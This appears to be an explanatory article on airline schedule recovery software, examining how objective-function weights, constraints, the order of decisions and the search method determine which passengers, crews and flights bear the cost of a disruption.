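# Whose Costs Count When an AI Optimiser Reschedules Disrupted Flights

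## How airlines repair a disrupted schedule

Airline schedule recovery, also known as disruption management, is the repair of a flight schedule on the day of operation, after bad weather, a technical fault, missing crew or an air traffic restriction has made the original plan unworkable. Operations controllers in the airline's control centre decide which flights to delay or cancel, which aircraft and crews will fly the rest, and how stranded passengers will travel. Some airlines give them a recovery optimiser, software that searches for a workable new schedule. It scores each possible schedule with an objective function, a formula that produces a single number, usually a sum of money, and looks for the schedule with the lowest score. Almost every repair makes somebody late, and the costs in the formula influence who is delayed.

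### How one late aircraft delays others

A short-haul aircraft flies several times a day. Between flights it needs a minimum time on the ground, called the turnaround, for passengers to get off, cleaning, refuelling and boarding. If it arrives too late to complete the turnaround before its next scheduled departure, that flight leaves late too, and the delay carries over to the day's later flights until spare time in the schedule absorbs it.

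Delays spread to other aircraft through crews, because pilots and cabin crew often change planes during a shift. A long delay can also push them past the legal limit on their working day, leaving the next flight without a crew. Connecting passengers can spread the delay too. The airline either holds their next flight, which delays everyone on it, or lets it leave without them.

The industry calls this knock-on lateness reactionary delay. It was the largest cause of delay in 2025, when the average flight left 14.6 minutes late, according to *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026), an annual review from EUROCONTROL, the body that manages Europe's air traffic network. Delay builds up over the day. From January to October 2025, the first flights of the morning left 6.6 minutes late on average, against 14.7 minutes for the whole day, according to EUROCONTROL's *Data Snapshot #59 on better "first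 wave" performance*.

### What a control centre can do

Controllers can delay a flight, cancel it, give it another aircraft or crew, and rebook its passengers. *Airline recovery problem under disruptions* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, illustrates the aircraft swap with two planes of the same type. The first has landed and is due to fly flight 2. The second is running late and is due to fly flight 4, which will leave late if nobody intervenes. Giving flight 4 to the first plane and its crew, and flight 2 to the second plane, can avoid the delay if flight 2 is scheduled late enough for the second plane to make it.

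Other remedies cost more. An airline can use reserve aircraft and crews, fly in an empty aircraft from another airport, or send crew as passengers to where they are needed, which takes seats that stranded travellers could have used. Airlines normally cancel outbound and return flights together, because cancelling only the outbound flight would leave no aircraft at the far end for the return.

Airlines have little time at any stage of the repair. Davies, Duque and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* that a plan to rebook passengers onto a flight leaving in 30 minutes is worthless if it takes 45 minutes to compute.

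### The aircraft, crew and passenger problems

Researchers divide the task into three problems. Aircraft recovery assigns a plane to every flight that will operate, so that each plane is in the right place, has time to turn round and reaches its scheduled maintenance. Crew recovery assigns qualified pilots and cabin crew to those flights within duty and rest rules. Passenger recovery rebooks travellers on the remaining seats at the lowest total cost of delays, downgrades and cancelled journeys.

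Many of these requirements are hard constraints, which a plan must satisfy whatever the cost. A plan that lacks an aircraft or a rested crew is therefore invalid, but a plan that doesn't carry the passengers can still be valid. Davies and colleagues point out that cancelling every booking is always a formally valid solution. The software avoids it only because of its very high cost.

Control centres have traditionally handled the problems in sequence. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers who often deal with the aircraft first, then the crews and finally the passengers, and who tend under pressure to take the first plan that works. The weakness of this approach is that a later step can undo an earlier one. In an example from *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (Airways Magazine, October 2026), controllers find a replacement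 for a late aircraft, and crew control then checks whether the proposed crew is allowed to fly it on the new timetable. If not, controllers have to start looking for an aircraft again.

Integrated recovery solves the problems together, although researchers use the term for different combinations of them. *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* (2026) combines flights, aircraft and passengers. A study at KLM, the Dutch airline, combines aircraft with pilots and counts the cost of broken passenger connections. The Lufthansa Group's system covers aircraft, crews and passengers.

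### How the software searches

The number of possible schedules is far too large to check one by one, and the methods differ in how they avoid doing so.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the problem as equations and inequalities. Some variables can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a given aircraft flies a given flight, while others, such as minutes of delay, can take any value in a range. A solver typically starts by allowing fractions, as if half an aircraft could fly, which makes the problem easy and gives a cost that no real plan can beat. It then splits the problem into branches that force the fractions to whole numbers, and discards any branch that cannot improve on the best plan found so far. This method gives a limit on how far the plan can be from the best possible one, but it can be slow. In the KLM study, a program of this kind that handled only aircraft took about 20 minutes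 on average.

Column generation adds options as it runs instead of listing them all at the start. In the Lufthansa Group's system, separate programs for aircraft, passengers and crew each generate partial plans with a cost attached. A central program picks one partial plan from each, making sure that all of them assume the same flight times. It also calculates prices for the flight times and seats, which show where a different partial plan would help most. For example, holding a flight for 40 minutes may add little to aircraft costs and save dozens of connections, and the prices pass that information between the programs. Each program then searches for new partial plans that are worthwhile at those prices, and the cycle repeats. It nearly always stops because time has run out, so controllers receive the best plan found, with no proof that it is the best possible.

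*Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, developed with KLM, that repairs schedules by simulated annealing. It starts from the broken schedule and changes it a little at a time. The program picks a problem at random, such as two flights that overlap on one aircraft, and tries a change that would fix it. If the new schedule is cheaper, the program keeps it. If the cost rises from c to c′, the program still keeps it with probability exp((c − c′)/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. A change that adds €100 has a 37% chance of being kept when T is 100, and less than 1% when T is 20. Accepting some cost increases early on lets the search escape from plans that no single small change can improve. The program also temporarily allows overlaps and breaches of duty limits, at a penalty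 that grows during the run.

Reinforcement learning trains a program on many simulated disruptions. The program receives a reward for good results and gradually adjusts its rule for choosing the next schedule change. De Bruin and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Ding and colleagues that learned which kind of change to try in each situation. It took 15 seconds to solve an artificial case with 931 flights.

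Only the last of these methods learns from experience, which is what most people now mean by AI. Rodrigues and colleagues make the same distinction, listing reinforcement learning under "Machine Learning and AI" and mixed-integer programming under exact optimisation. The other methods count as AI in the older, broader sense of automated search and problem solving. AI and optimisation research have long shared techniques, and one of the Lufthansa Group's solvers uses an idea from a 1995 artificial intelligence conference. Whether or not a method learns, people decide beforehand what counts as a good schedule.

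### Solving in sequence and solving together

In the KLM study, De Bruin and colleagues directly compared four methods on the airline's European network of roughly 500 flights a day, allowing repairs over the following 72 hours. In one set of tests, they gave every flight then under way a 25% chance of a delay, with delays averaging 30 minutes, and repeated this 25 times at each of four times of day. They measured the results partly in non-performance cost, KLM's term for the cost of delays, cancellations and missed connections. They altered the airline's cost figures to protect confidential data. The averages below cover the disruptions that all four methods could solve.

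| Method | Flights over 15 minutes late | Cancelled flights | Missed connections | Non-performance cost | Disruptions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay later flights, cancel where that fails | 19.8 | 0.0 | 75.9 | baseline | 64% |
| Aircraft by mixed-integer programming, then crew by delaying | 52.8 | 4.6 | 66.1 | +47% | 64% |
| Aircraft by simulated annealing, then crew by delaying | 25.2 | 0.1 | 54.2 | −18% | 94% |
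| Aircraft and crew together by simulated annealing | 13.2 | 0.2 | 44.7 | −42% | 100% |

The near-perfect aircraft plan led to the worst overall result. It reshuffled aircraft across the whole network to save money, making four times as many changes as the annealing version. This created crew problems that the second step could solve only by delaying and cancelling flights. When the researchers added a penalty for each change, the plan's non-performance cost fell to 3% below the baseline, compared with 35% below for the integrated method under the same penalty.

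The fairest measure of what integration adds is the gap between the two annealing methods, 18% against 42%. Even this gap probably overstates the benefit, because the crew step in the sequential versions could delay or cancel flights but could not swap crews, which a human crew desk would do.

### Flight delay and passenger delay

Flight delay is how late an aircraft arrives. Passenger delay is how late a traveller reaches the final destination, including time lost to cancellations and missed connections. Suppose a flight lands at a hub 40 minutes late, and a passenger on it misses a connection that runs on time. The next flight leaves four hours later, so the passenger arrives four hours late, while total flight delay is 40 minutes. Holding the connecting flight for 20 minutes would have raised total flight delay to 60 minutes and cut this passenger's delay to 20 minutes, but everyone else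 on that flight would also have arrived 20 minutes late.

De Bruin and colleagues measured the same conflict by giving their program a different objective. The new objective gave each late flight a fixed penalty, ten times as large if the delay exceeded 15 minutes, and left out connections. In the flight-delay tests, the average number of flights more than 15 minutes late fell from 13.3 to 6.9, but missed connections rose from 44.7 to 62.3.

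EUROCONTROL says that airlines' practice of "prioritising punctuality over passenger connections" helped to reduce knock-on delay in 2025. This policy helps travellers later in the day but harms those who miss a connection because of it. EUROCONTROL's figures measure the departure delays of flights, so they reflect the reduced delay but not the missed connections.

### What airlines use

The best documented system in service is the Operations Decision Support Suite, or OPSD, which Google and the Lufthansa Group began developing in 2019. Swiss International Air Lines (SWISS), a Lufthansa subsidiary, uses it every day, and the group is extending it to its other airlines. The published account is by Davies and colleagues, who work for Google and the airlines. Most of the labour went into reconciling the airlines' separate databases, which took about 20 developers four years. Five people built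 the solvers.

OPSD has two main solvers. The IrrOptimizer handles disruptions as they happen, using the column generation described above. The Schedule Optimizer can run overnight, when most aircraft are on the ground or on predictable long-haul flights, to improve the schedule left by the day's hurried repairs. It reassigns aircraft using mixed-integer programming but is not allowed to cancel or retime flights, and a separate program checks that crews can still operate the new schedule. Much of the benefit comes from putting the most fuel-efficient aircraft on the right routes, since a new, recently serviced plane can burn up to 10% less fuel than an older one of the same type. The Schedule Optimizer also leaves a few minutes between most flights to absorb small delays, and some gaps long enough for one aircraft to stand in for another.

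SWISS used the Schedule Optimizer on 1,038 days between January 2022 and January 2025. Since January 2022, controllers have accepted 222,714 changes suggested by OPSD's solvers, 26% of all the changes they made. By January 2025 the Schedule Optimizer had saved 8.5 million Swiss francs in fuel, landing, parking and handling costs, and it accounts for the vast majority of the money OPSD has saved. Those savings are good evidence that OPSD cuts operating costs but very little evidence of how it distributes the harm of a disruption, because the Schedule Optimizer cannot delay or cancel flights.

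Evidence on the disruption side is thinner. The passenger solver has run only since February 2025, but with it SWISS now reroutes passengers as soon as a problem appears, instead of waiting until they reach a hub. Some can therefore travel through a different hub and arrive sooner. Davies and colleagues give one example of the financial effect, from shortly before the official launch, when a long-haul aircraft needed unexpected maintenance. The solver's plan was estimated to be more than $200,000 cheaper than that of a controller with over ten years' experience. The estimate came from OPSD's own costing tool, so this single case shows that the solver was better at minimising cost as OPSD measures it.

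KLM's program is at an earlier stage. In tests on the airline's real network with simulated disruptions, it produced results in under 30 seconds on average. A KLM vice president calls it "a possible game-changer", but De Bruin and colleagues do not report using it in live operations.

Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from suppliers. In November 2025 Rodrigues and colleagues, presenting their own company's recovery system, wrote that adoption in control centres "remains limited", and blamed incompatible data systems, computing time and the need to keep people in charge. Newer reports suggest wider use. A data scientist at GE Aerospace, the engine maker, told an industry summit in July 2026 that three major US airlines use its recovery solver, according to CAPA's *GE Aerospace staff data scientist*, an aviation news report. In August, McLauchlan (2026), in *How Air Transat hopes StratosX's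 AI will help it fight flight disruptions*, reported that Air Transat, a Canadian leisure airline, was deploying a platform it is still developing with StratosX, a start-up of about ten people. StratosX says the product uses predictive modelling and generative AI to recommend new routes for aircraft and passengers.

More than 90 airlines use software from Flightscape every day, according to SITA, the aviation technology company that agreed in October 2026 to buy the business for $500 million. Flightscape's products range from flight planning to in-flight services, according to Airways Magazine, so this figure is not a count of airlines that use a recovery optimiser.

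At SWISS, the operations controller makes the final decision and can accept, change or reject OPSD's plan. Controllers sometimes change a plan because they have information the system lacks. They also still plan and carry out about three-quarters of all schedule changes themselves.

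## How an objective function weights people

How a recovery optimiser treats passengers, crews and the airline depends on which losses go into its objective function and at what price. De Bruin and colleagues publish the formula from their KLM study, although not the airline's real prices. In simplified notation it is:

total cost = Σ (O + R) + Σ K + Σ D(d) + Σ M

The program adds O and R for every flight that operates. O is the cost of flying it with a particular aircraft, including fuel, maintenance and depreciation. R is the reassignment cost of substituting a different type of aircraft, for example one with too few seats for everyone booked. K is the cost of cancelling a flight, D(d) is the cost of delaying a flight by d minutes, and M is the cost of breaking a passenger connection between two flights.

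The delay cost D rises in steps. If one step ran from 15 to 30 minutes, a flight 29 minutes late would have the same delay cost as one 16 minutes late, so recovering those 13 minutes would not lower the total cost unless it saved a connection or another flight. Each flight has its own K and D and each connection has its own M, so the airline can favour some flights and connections over others.

Non-performance cost, which KLM uses to gauge the impact on passengers, is the sum of the K, D and M terms. It leaves out R, so when passengers lose their seats because of a switch to a smaller aircraft, the total cost rises but the non-performance cost does not.

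Putting everything into one currency lets the program trade any of these losses for any other. De Bruin and colleagues point out that delaying a flight can then lower the total cost, because more passengers catch it.

### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio of two prices determines how much of one harm the program will accept to avoid another. If cancelling a flight cost €20,000 and breaking a connection cost €500, the program would break up to 40 connections to save one flight, other things being equal. These prices are invented because KLM's are confidential.

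*Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* does print its weights, which the researchers took from earlier studies. A minute of flight delay costs $100, and a minute of one passenger's delay costs $0.64. Cancelling a flight costs $25,000, less the cost of the fuel it would have burned, and leaving a passenger without a journey costs $2,500. The smallest test case has 12 flights, three aircraft and 656 passengers, and air traffic restrictions have disrupted its schedule. Under these weights, the cost of the program's plan breaks down as follows.

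| Item | Amount | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled flights | 2 | $25,000 each | $50,000 |
| Flight delay | 235 minutes | $100 a minute | $23,500 |
| Passengers without a journey | 40 | $2,500 each | $100,000 |
| Passenger delay | 43,150 minutes | $0.64 a minute | $27,616 |
| Fuel and carbon saved | 3,028 kg of fuel, 9,538 kg of CO₂ | $1 and $0.02 a kg | −$3,219 |
| Total | | | $197,897 |

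The objective function gives one minute of flight delay the same weight as 156 minutes of passenger delay, whether the aircraft is full or nearly empty. The passengers' delays total 719 hours and the flights' delays less than four, yet the two totals count about equally.

Leaving one passenger behind weighs as much as 3,906 minutes of passenger delay, or about 65 hours. The program plans only one day ahead, so delaying a passenger can never weigh more than leaving that passenger behind. It leaves people behind only when it cannot find them seats, or when seating them would add a larger penalty elsewhere in the network.

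Cancelling a flight weighs as much as 250 minutes of flight delay, before counting the fuel saved or the effect on passengers. The program cannot delay any flight by more than 120 minutes, so on these two terms alone it would never cancel a flight just to spare that flight a delay. Cancelling becomes worthwhile when one late aircraft would hold up several flights. When the researchers varied the weights in a larger case with 121 flights, the plans changed as expected. A higher weight on flight delay produced less delay and more cancelled flights. Giving more weight to leaving passengers behind meant that more of them travelled, but with more delay in total.

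### Prices, limits, omissions and the order of work

Designers can put a price on people's losses, leave those losses out of the formula, protect people with a hard constraint, or consider their interests only after settling everything else.

Assigning a cost to a loss makes an optimiser count that loss but doesn't rule it out. According to Davies and colleagues, passenger costs make up the largest part of a plan's total in OPSD, the Lufthansa Group's system, and the developers set them by hand in consultation with operations controllers. Passengers' interests therefore carry a lot of weight, but no individual passenger is guaranteed a minimum outcome. If the savings elsewhere are large enough, the plan with the lowest total cost will strand somebody.

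A hard constraint, by contrast, rules out any breach of a limit but gives no protection short of a breach. KLM's program must respect European limits on pilots' working hours and rest, whatever the saving from breaking them. But the formula contains no term for crews, so if the flights' costs are equal, a plan that keeps a pilot at work until a minute before the legal limit scores the same as one that lets the pilot finish on time.

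Designers choose whether to make a rule a strict constraint or attach a penalty to breaking it, and they treat aircraft maintenance differently. KLM's program takes maintenance appointments as fixed. AIRS, the recovery system that Rodrigues and colleagues describe, allows a plan to miss one at a high penalty, because a strict rule could leave no valid plan in a severe disruption. An aircraft that misses its maintenance in AIRS gets no further flights. OPSD's disruption solver can also cancel maintenance for a penalty.

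A loss that is left out of an optimiser has a weight of zero. The choice of objective can leave a loss out. Wu and colleagues list 19 studies of aircraft recovery, of which nine minimise delay time, six minimise total recovery cost and three maximise profit. An objective that only adds up the minutes by which flights are late ignores how many people are on board and whether they have a connection to catch. The scope of the software can also leave a loss out. KLM's program schedules pilots but not cabin crew, so it neither penalises nor limits disruption to cabin crew. Its developers say that the method would extend to them.

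The order of decisions matters because each one limits those that follow. Maher, in *A novel passenger recovery approach for the integrated airline recovery problem*, says that airlines usually leave passengers until last because the direct costs of disrupting them are hard to quantify. By then the flight times, aircraft and crews are fixed. Even a carefully calibrated objective for the passenger stage may therefore produce poor results, because it can only compare ways of filling the remaining seats.

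AIRS, a recent example, first schedules aircraft and crews together without directly considering passengers' itineraries. This stage penalises delay minutes, cancellations and missed maintenance. It can also penalise unused airport slots, the airline's rights to take off or land at a given time, because an airline may lose a slot that it leaves empty too often. An empty slot can therefore carry a penalty at this stage, while a broken itinerary carries none. The second stage assigns passengers to the new schedule and adjusts it to get more of them to their destinations, as long as the aircraft and crew plan remains valid. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the split may disrupt itineraries more than necessary, but they accept it because it makes the problem much smaller and faster to solve.

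Maher's remedy is to make rebooking part of the decision to cancel. Suppose an airline must cancel one of two flights, each with 100 passengers. One is followed by a flight on the same route with 100 empty seats, and the other is the last flight of the day. With a fixed price per cancelled flight, cancelling either one costs the same. Maher replaces the single "cancel" option with many, each specifying how many passengers would move to which later flights. The cost of an option depends on how long those passengers would wait and how many would be stranded, so cancelling the earlier flight costs less. In Maher's tests this approach lowered the airline's costs and got more passengers through the network. Maher designed it for airlines whose passengers mostly take a single flight, so it does not handle the connections that matter so much at a hub.

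OPSD counts passenger costs from the outset by initially assuming that no one can be rebooked. Cancelling a flight then costs as much as cancelling the journey of everyone booked on it. Delaying a flight costs the delay to everyone on board, plus the cancelled journeys of those who would miss a connection. These estimates are deliberately too high, and the system replaces them with better ones as it finds actual rebookings. Until then, they make the aircraft and crew programs less likely to select plans that would be bad for passengers.

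### Whether to hold a flight

The choice of objective can determine whether an airline holds a flight for late passengers. In an example with invented figures, a flight with 150 people aboard is ready to leave, but 20 connecting passengers are running late. The airline can hold the flight for 40 minutes, or let it go and send the 20 on another flight that gets them there 300 minutes late.

Holding the flight makes 170 people 40 minutes late, a total of 6,800 passenger-minutes. Leaving makes 20 people 300 minutes late, a total of 6,000. Holding costs the airline €1,500. Leaving costs it €300 in meals, or €5,300 if it also owes each of the 20 passengers €250 in compensation.

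| What the objective minimises | Hold | Leave | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total passenger delay | 6,800 minutes | 6,000 minutes | Leave |
| Longest delay for any passenger | 40 minutes | 300 minutes | Hold |
| Late departures | 1 | 0 | Leave |
| Airline's bill without compensation | €1,500 | €300 | Leave |
| Airline's bill with compensation | €1,500 | €5,300 | Hold |

Two of these rules count only passengers' time, but they give different results. Minimising total delay treats 300 minutes for one person as equal to ten minutes each for 30 people. Minimising the longest delay counts only the worst-off passenger's wait, so it would mean holding the flight however many people were on board. Minimising total delay only narrowly favours not holding. If the wait were 35 minutes instead of 40, holding would cause 5,950 passenger-minutes of delay, and this rule would favour it.

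Many objectives could fall between these two. One could make each extra minute count more than the last, for instance by squaring each passenger's delay before adding them up. Holding the flight then scores 272,000 and leaving scores 1,800,000, so the flight waits. Rodrigues and colleagues cite research that proposes delay costs that curve in this way, and note that other studies use one straight line, or several joined together, to keep the computation manageable. Using a single straight line, the simplest case, has a moral consequence because a passenger's fifth hour of waiting then counts no more than the first.

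The airline's bill doesn't measure anyone's time, but minimising it can favour either group. Holding the flight becomes the cheaper plan if compensation exceeds €60 per stranded passenger. A later section looks at whether real compensation rules have this effect.

Adding a charge for flight delay has the opposite effect. With the published weights described above, holding the flight costs $4,352 in passengers' time, close to the $3,840 cost of leaving. The $4,000 charge for the flight's 40-minute delay raises the cost of holding to $8,352, more than twice the cost of leaving.

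Constraints and the order in which the airline makes decisions can determine the outcome before any of these comparisons. If waiting more than 30 minutes would put the crew over its duty limit, the airline cannot hold the flight for 40 minutes unless it finds another crew. And if the airline fixes departure times before it considers passengers, the flight will leave without the 20 latecomers under every rule in the table.

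### Scoring punctuality instead of cost

The punctuality experiment in the KLM study shows how changing the objective affects a whole network. De Bruin and colleagues kept the same search program but replaced KLM's estimated costs with fixed penalties for late flights and ignored connections. They then used the original costs to price both sets of plans.

| Average per disruption | Estimated cost | Punctuality score |
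|---|---|---|
| Delayed flights | 44.84 | 26.62 |
| Flights over 15 minutes late | 13.27 | 6.90 |
| Cancelled flights | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Missed connections | 44.66 | 62.30 |
| Non-performance cost | baseline | +15.88% |
| Total cost | baseline | +0.21% |

For every additional flight that optimising for the punctuality score kept within 15 minutes of schedule, passengers missed almost three more connections. Travellers without a connection benefited because fewer of their flights were late and almost none were cancelled under either objective.

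The higher cost of the punctuality plans is to be expected, because the researchers measured cost with KLM's prices, and the other plans had been designed to minimise cost at those prices. The counts of late flights and missed connections are more informative because they don't depend on KLM's prices, but they don't show which part of the change caused the harm. The punctuality score both changed the price of delay and removed the price of missed connections, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately. An airline that rewarded punctuality but kept a price on missed connections might have far fewer of them.

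Another potential weakness of the fixed penalty is that it stays the same however far a delay runs past 15 minutes, so it does not directly prevent a 20-minute delay from growing to an hour. That did not happen in these tests, where the longest delay averaged about 46 minutes under both objectives.

The researchers repeated the comparison for disruptions that made an aircraft, a crew or both unavailable for 6 to 12 hours. On average, only about four flights needed a new plan. Using the punctuality score led to fewer delayed flights, fewer cancellations (0.33 against 0.55) and slightly fewer missed connections (2.00 against 2.15), yet non-performance cost was 50% higher. Fewer delays, cancellations and missed connections can cost more in total if they affect flights or connections with high non-performance costs. With so few flights affected, a different choice of flight can change the percentage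 a lot, and De Bruin and colleagues treat these results as inconclusive. Still, the example shows why an airline's total delays and cancellations aren't enough to judge how well it has met its own objective.

Passengers can also lose out when the objective function penalises changes to the airline's plans. Controllers often prefer a repair that stays close to the original schedule, because they must tell crews, airports and ground staff about every change. In the KLM study, the penalty for each change cut the integrated method's saving in non-performance cost from 42% to 35%.

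### How the search method affects passengers

The objective function ranks only the plans that the program finds, and the program examines a tiny fraction of the possible plans. Two programs with the same objective function can therefore treat passengers differently.

De Bruin and colleagues compared an exact solver with simulated annealing, a form of local search, for repairing the aircraft schedule alone after flight delays. Both methods minimised KLM's costs. The exact solver used mixed-integer programming and came within 0.03% of the best possible cost on average. Compared with simply delaying later flights, it reduced total cost by 1.45%, and local search reduced it by 1.17%. But the exact solver cancelled 4.31 flights per disruption, against 0.15 for local search.

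The exact solver therefore had a higher non-performance cost but a lower total cost, because it saved more on operations. Under KLM's formula, a flight that doesn't operate adds no operating cost, so cancelling it lowers the total whenever the saving exceeds the cost assigned to disappointing its passengers. An exact solver will find and make such cancellations throughout the network, including on flights that the original disruption didn't affect.

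Local search rarely cancels flights because it works on one problem at a time and seldom tries cancellation as the remedy. It also lists every cancelled flight as a problem, so later steps try to reinstate it. Cancellation becomes more attractive if it also removes a conflict, such as two flights overlapping on one aircraft, because the program's penalty for conflicts grows during the run. Overall, though, the method behaves as if the formula penalised cancellations more heavily than it does. This protects passengers whose flights would otherwise be cancelled, but others fare somewhat worse. Local search left 10.06 flights more than 15 minutes late, compared with 7.78 for the exact solver, and 46.53 missed connections, compared with 44.57.

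The comparison is flawed because the exact solver looked only 36 hours ahead, so that it could finish in a reasonable time, while local search looked 72 hours ahead. A shorter horizon leaves less time to bring aircraft back to where they should be, which might force some cancellations. The tests do not show how much of the difference comes from the horizon and how much from the search method.

Another experiment avoids this problem by changing only how local search chooses its next step. The simplest version makes one suitable change at random. A more careful version generates up to 25 candidates for each kind of change and picks the one that lowers the cost most. The careful version achieved a slightly lower total cost, the only measure the program was minimising, both after flight delays and when aircraft or crews were unavailable. Compared with the simplest version, it reduced non-performance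 cost by 10% after flight delays. When aircraft or crews were unavailable, it raised non-performance cost by 77% while lowering total cost by 0.02%.

This can happen because total cost includes three days of operating KLM's entire European network, and passenger costs are small by comparison. Switching to the punctuality score added nearly 18 missed connections per disruption but changed total cost by only 0.21%. Plans that differ greatly for passengers can therefore have almost the same total cost, and the optimiser's choice between them may depend on small operating savings or on chance.

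Whether a passenger gets a journey may also depend on when the program stops. In tests, the sparse-dense method could stop once its plan was provably within 5% of the best possible cost. After a set of cancellations in the largest network tested, with 372 flights and 27,189 passengers, it took just over nine minutes to produce a plan that left 37 passengers without a journey. A more detailed version of the model ran past its 30-minute limit and left 33. At $2,500 each, the four extra passengers account for slightly more than the entire $9,442 difference in cost between the two plans. An airline that needed an answer within ten minutes would have left those four behind, although both versions used the same weights.

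### When it is cheaper to leave passengers behind

A weight meant to help passengers can harm them if it is out of proportion to the others. *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* (2026) tests such a weight. Passengers generally dislike having their travel plans changed, so the model can include a penalty for each unfamiliar flight in a passenger's new itinerary. In a case with 121 flights and 5,332 passengers, the researchers raised this penalty in steps from its default of zero and kept the penalty for leaving a passenger without a journey at $2,500.

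At the standard setting, every passenger had a way to travel under the plan. As the charge rose, fewer passengers had their itineraries changed, as intended, but some passengers were left with no way to travel. Once the charge exceeded $2,500, the program stopped rebooking, so passengers either kept their original itinerary or stayed behind.

In the objective function, rebooking a passenger costs the change charge multiplied by the number of new flights, plus $0.64 for each minute of delay. Leaving the passenger behind costs $2,500. If a passenger would arrive 300 minutes late, the delay costs $192, so rebooking is worthwhile only while the change charge is below $2,308 for a passenger who needs one replacement flight, or $1,154 for one who needs two. As the charge rises, passengers who need more replacement flights are therefore the first to lose their chance of being rebooked. Above $2,500,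 rebooking costs more than leaving the passenger behind, even if a single replacement flight would get them there on time.

No constraint stops the model from stranding a passenger to avoid the penalty for rebooking them, because it requires only that each passenger either has an itinerary or counts as unassigned. The passenger's only protection is the penalty for leaving them unassigned. To rule out this outcome, that penalty must exceed the penalty for the worst itinerary the model allows, which can include up to four flights. A designer who raises the penalty for changes without checking that limit may believe the software has become more considerate when it could now strand more passengers.

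## Passengers' lost time and the airline's bill

A disruption costs the airline money and costs its passengers time. An optimiser that minimises the airline's bill takes account of the lost time only as far as the airline expects to pay for it. The University of Westminster's *The cost of passenger delay to airlines in Europe* (2015), which updates figures that EUROCONTROL had adopted, divides the cost of passenger delay into three layers:

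- Hard costs are what the airline pays out for meals, hotels, rebooking, refunds and compensation.
- Goodwill costs, which the study calls soft costs, are the revenue an airline loses later because delayed passengers book elsewhere.
- Internalised costs fall on passengers and nobody reimburses them. A traveller might lose business by arriving late at a meeting, or miss part of a social occasion.

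Compensation is in principle meant to offset the internalised costs, so adding the airline's compensation payments to the full value of passengers' lost time counts some of the harm twice. Hard and goodwill costs belong in an airline's objective function even if the airline cares only about profit, but internalised costs are weighted only if somebody decides to include them.

### How OPSD prices a delay

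OPSD gives every booking its own costs for a delay, a change of cabin and a cancelled journey. Davies and colleagues explain that these costs come partly from the penalties in passenger-rights law. The developers add an estimate of the revenue the airline will lose because inconvenienced passengers are less likely to book again, then calibrate the result with controllers.

Legal penalties and future revenue don't measure lost time directly. If a passenger arrives two hours late, too soon to qualify for compensation, and was never going to fly with the airline again, together they put the cost of that delay close to zero. Calibrating the weights by hand can correct this, because controllers may think two hours matters whatever the passenger does next. But the weights then depend partly on the controllers' judgement, which makes them hard for an outsider to reconstruct.

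OPSD's costing tool gives passengers more weight in one respect. Its $200,000 estimate of the saving on the broken long-haul aircraft assumed that every passenger would claim all the compensation legally due. The estimate also included hotels, rebooking and the operating cost of cancelled flights. Many passengers never claim, so an airline forecasting its spending would use a lower figure, and the $200,000 probably overstates the cash saved.

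### What each layer costs

The University of Westminster published reference values for 15 aircraft types, in 2014 prices. The table shows its middle estimates for an Airbus A320, a common short-haul aircraft. The last column is an illustration based on an assumed 150 people on board, with their time valued at €20 an hour, roughly EUROCONTROL's rate for personal travel.

| Flight delay | Hard cost | Goodwill cost | Passengers' time |
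|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | €290 | €20 | €750 |
| 30 minutes | €1,000 | €110 | €1,500 |
| 60 minutes | €3,440 | €590 | €3,000 |
| 120 minutes | €11,880 | €1,620 | €6,000 |
| 180 minutes | €24,480 | €2,460 | €9,000 |
| 300 minutes | €60,910 | €4,110 | €15,000 |

On these figures, the airline's bill for a 15-minute delay is less than half the value of passengers' lost time, but for a three-hour delay it is about three times that value. An optimiser using the airline's costs would therefore underprice short delays and put a high price on long ones. However, the comparison understates passengers' losses from long delays, because the last column counts only the lateness of the flight. It leaves out the extra hours of anyone who misses a connection, and it values every hour equally.

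The hard costs are uncertain. The University of Westminster found too little evidence to recalculate them, so it raised its 2010 values for inflation and updated the number of seats and passengers. It also estimated the cost of each legal entitlement. For a short-haul passenger delayed between five and ten hours, it assumed a 10% chance that the airline pays €265 for rebooking, an 80% chance that it provides €15 of food and drink, and an 11% chance that it pays €250 in compensation. The expected cost is €66. For a passenger who asks for a refund instead, the expected cost under the study's assumptions is about €278. If 80% wait and 20% take the refund, as the study assumes, the average is about €108. The reference values for a 300-minute delay come to about €400 per passenger on a flight carrying 150 people.

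Goodwill is harder still to measure. The University of Westminster describes passengers' dissatisfaction with a curve that stays low for short delays, rises quickly as patience runs out and then levels off. For the A320, goodwill costs rise by about €1 a minute over the first 15 minutes, €19 a minute between 60 and 90 minutes, and €14 a minute after two hours. The total is small next to the hard costs, although, according to the study, goodwill is often a dominant part of the cost of unpunctuality. One likely reason is that the method scales the loss down when it is used for a whole network of airlines, because a passenger who leaves one airline usually joins another and the industry keeps most of the revenue. A single airline would lose more, so it would need a higher goodwill price in its own objective. Together, hard and goodwill costs typically exceed other delay costs such as crew and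 maintenance, according to *The cost of delay to air transport in Europe*.

Estimates of the value of passengers' time depend heavily on the method used. Economists estimate what travellers would pay to save an hour, or what they would accept as compensation for losing one. EUROCONTROL's *Passenger value of time* recommends €20.47 an hour for personal trips and €49.98 for business trips, in 2022 prices. Both figures come from a 2006 European study, adjusted for inflation. The page also lists a French government value of €59.80 for holiday travel and a British value of €8.60 for leisure travel, a sevenfold difference. It warns that the value of an hour rises with the length of the delay, which none of these figures reflects.

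### Who bears more of the cost

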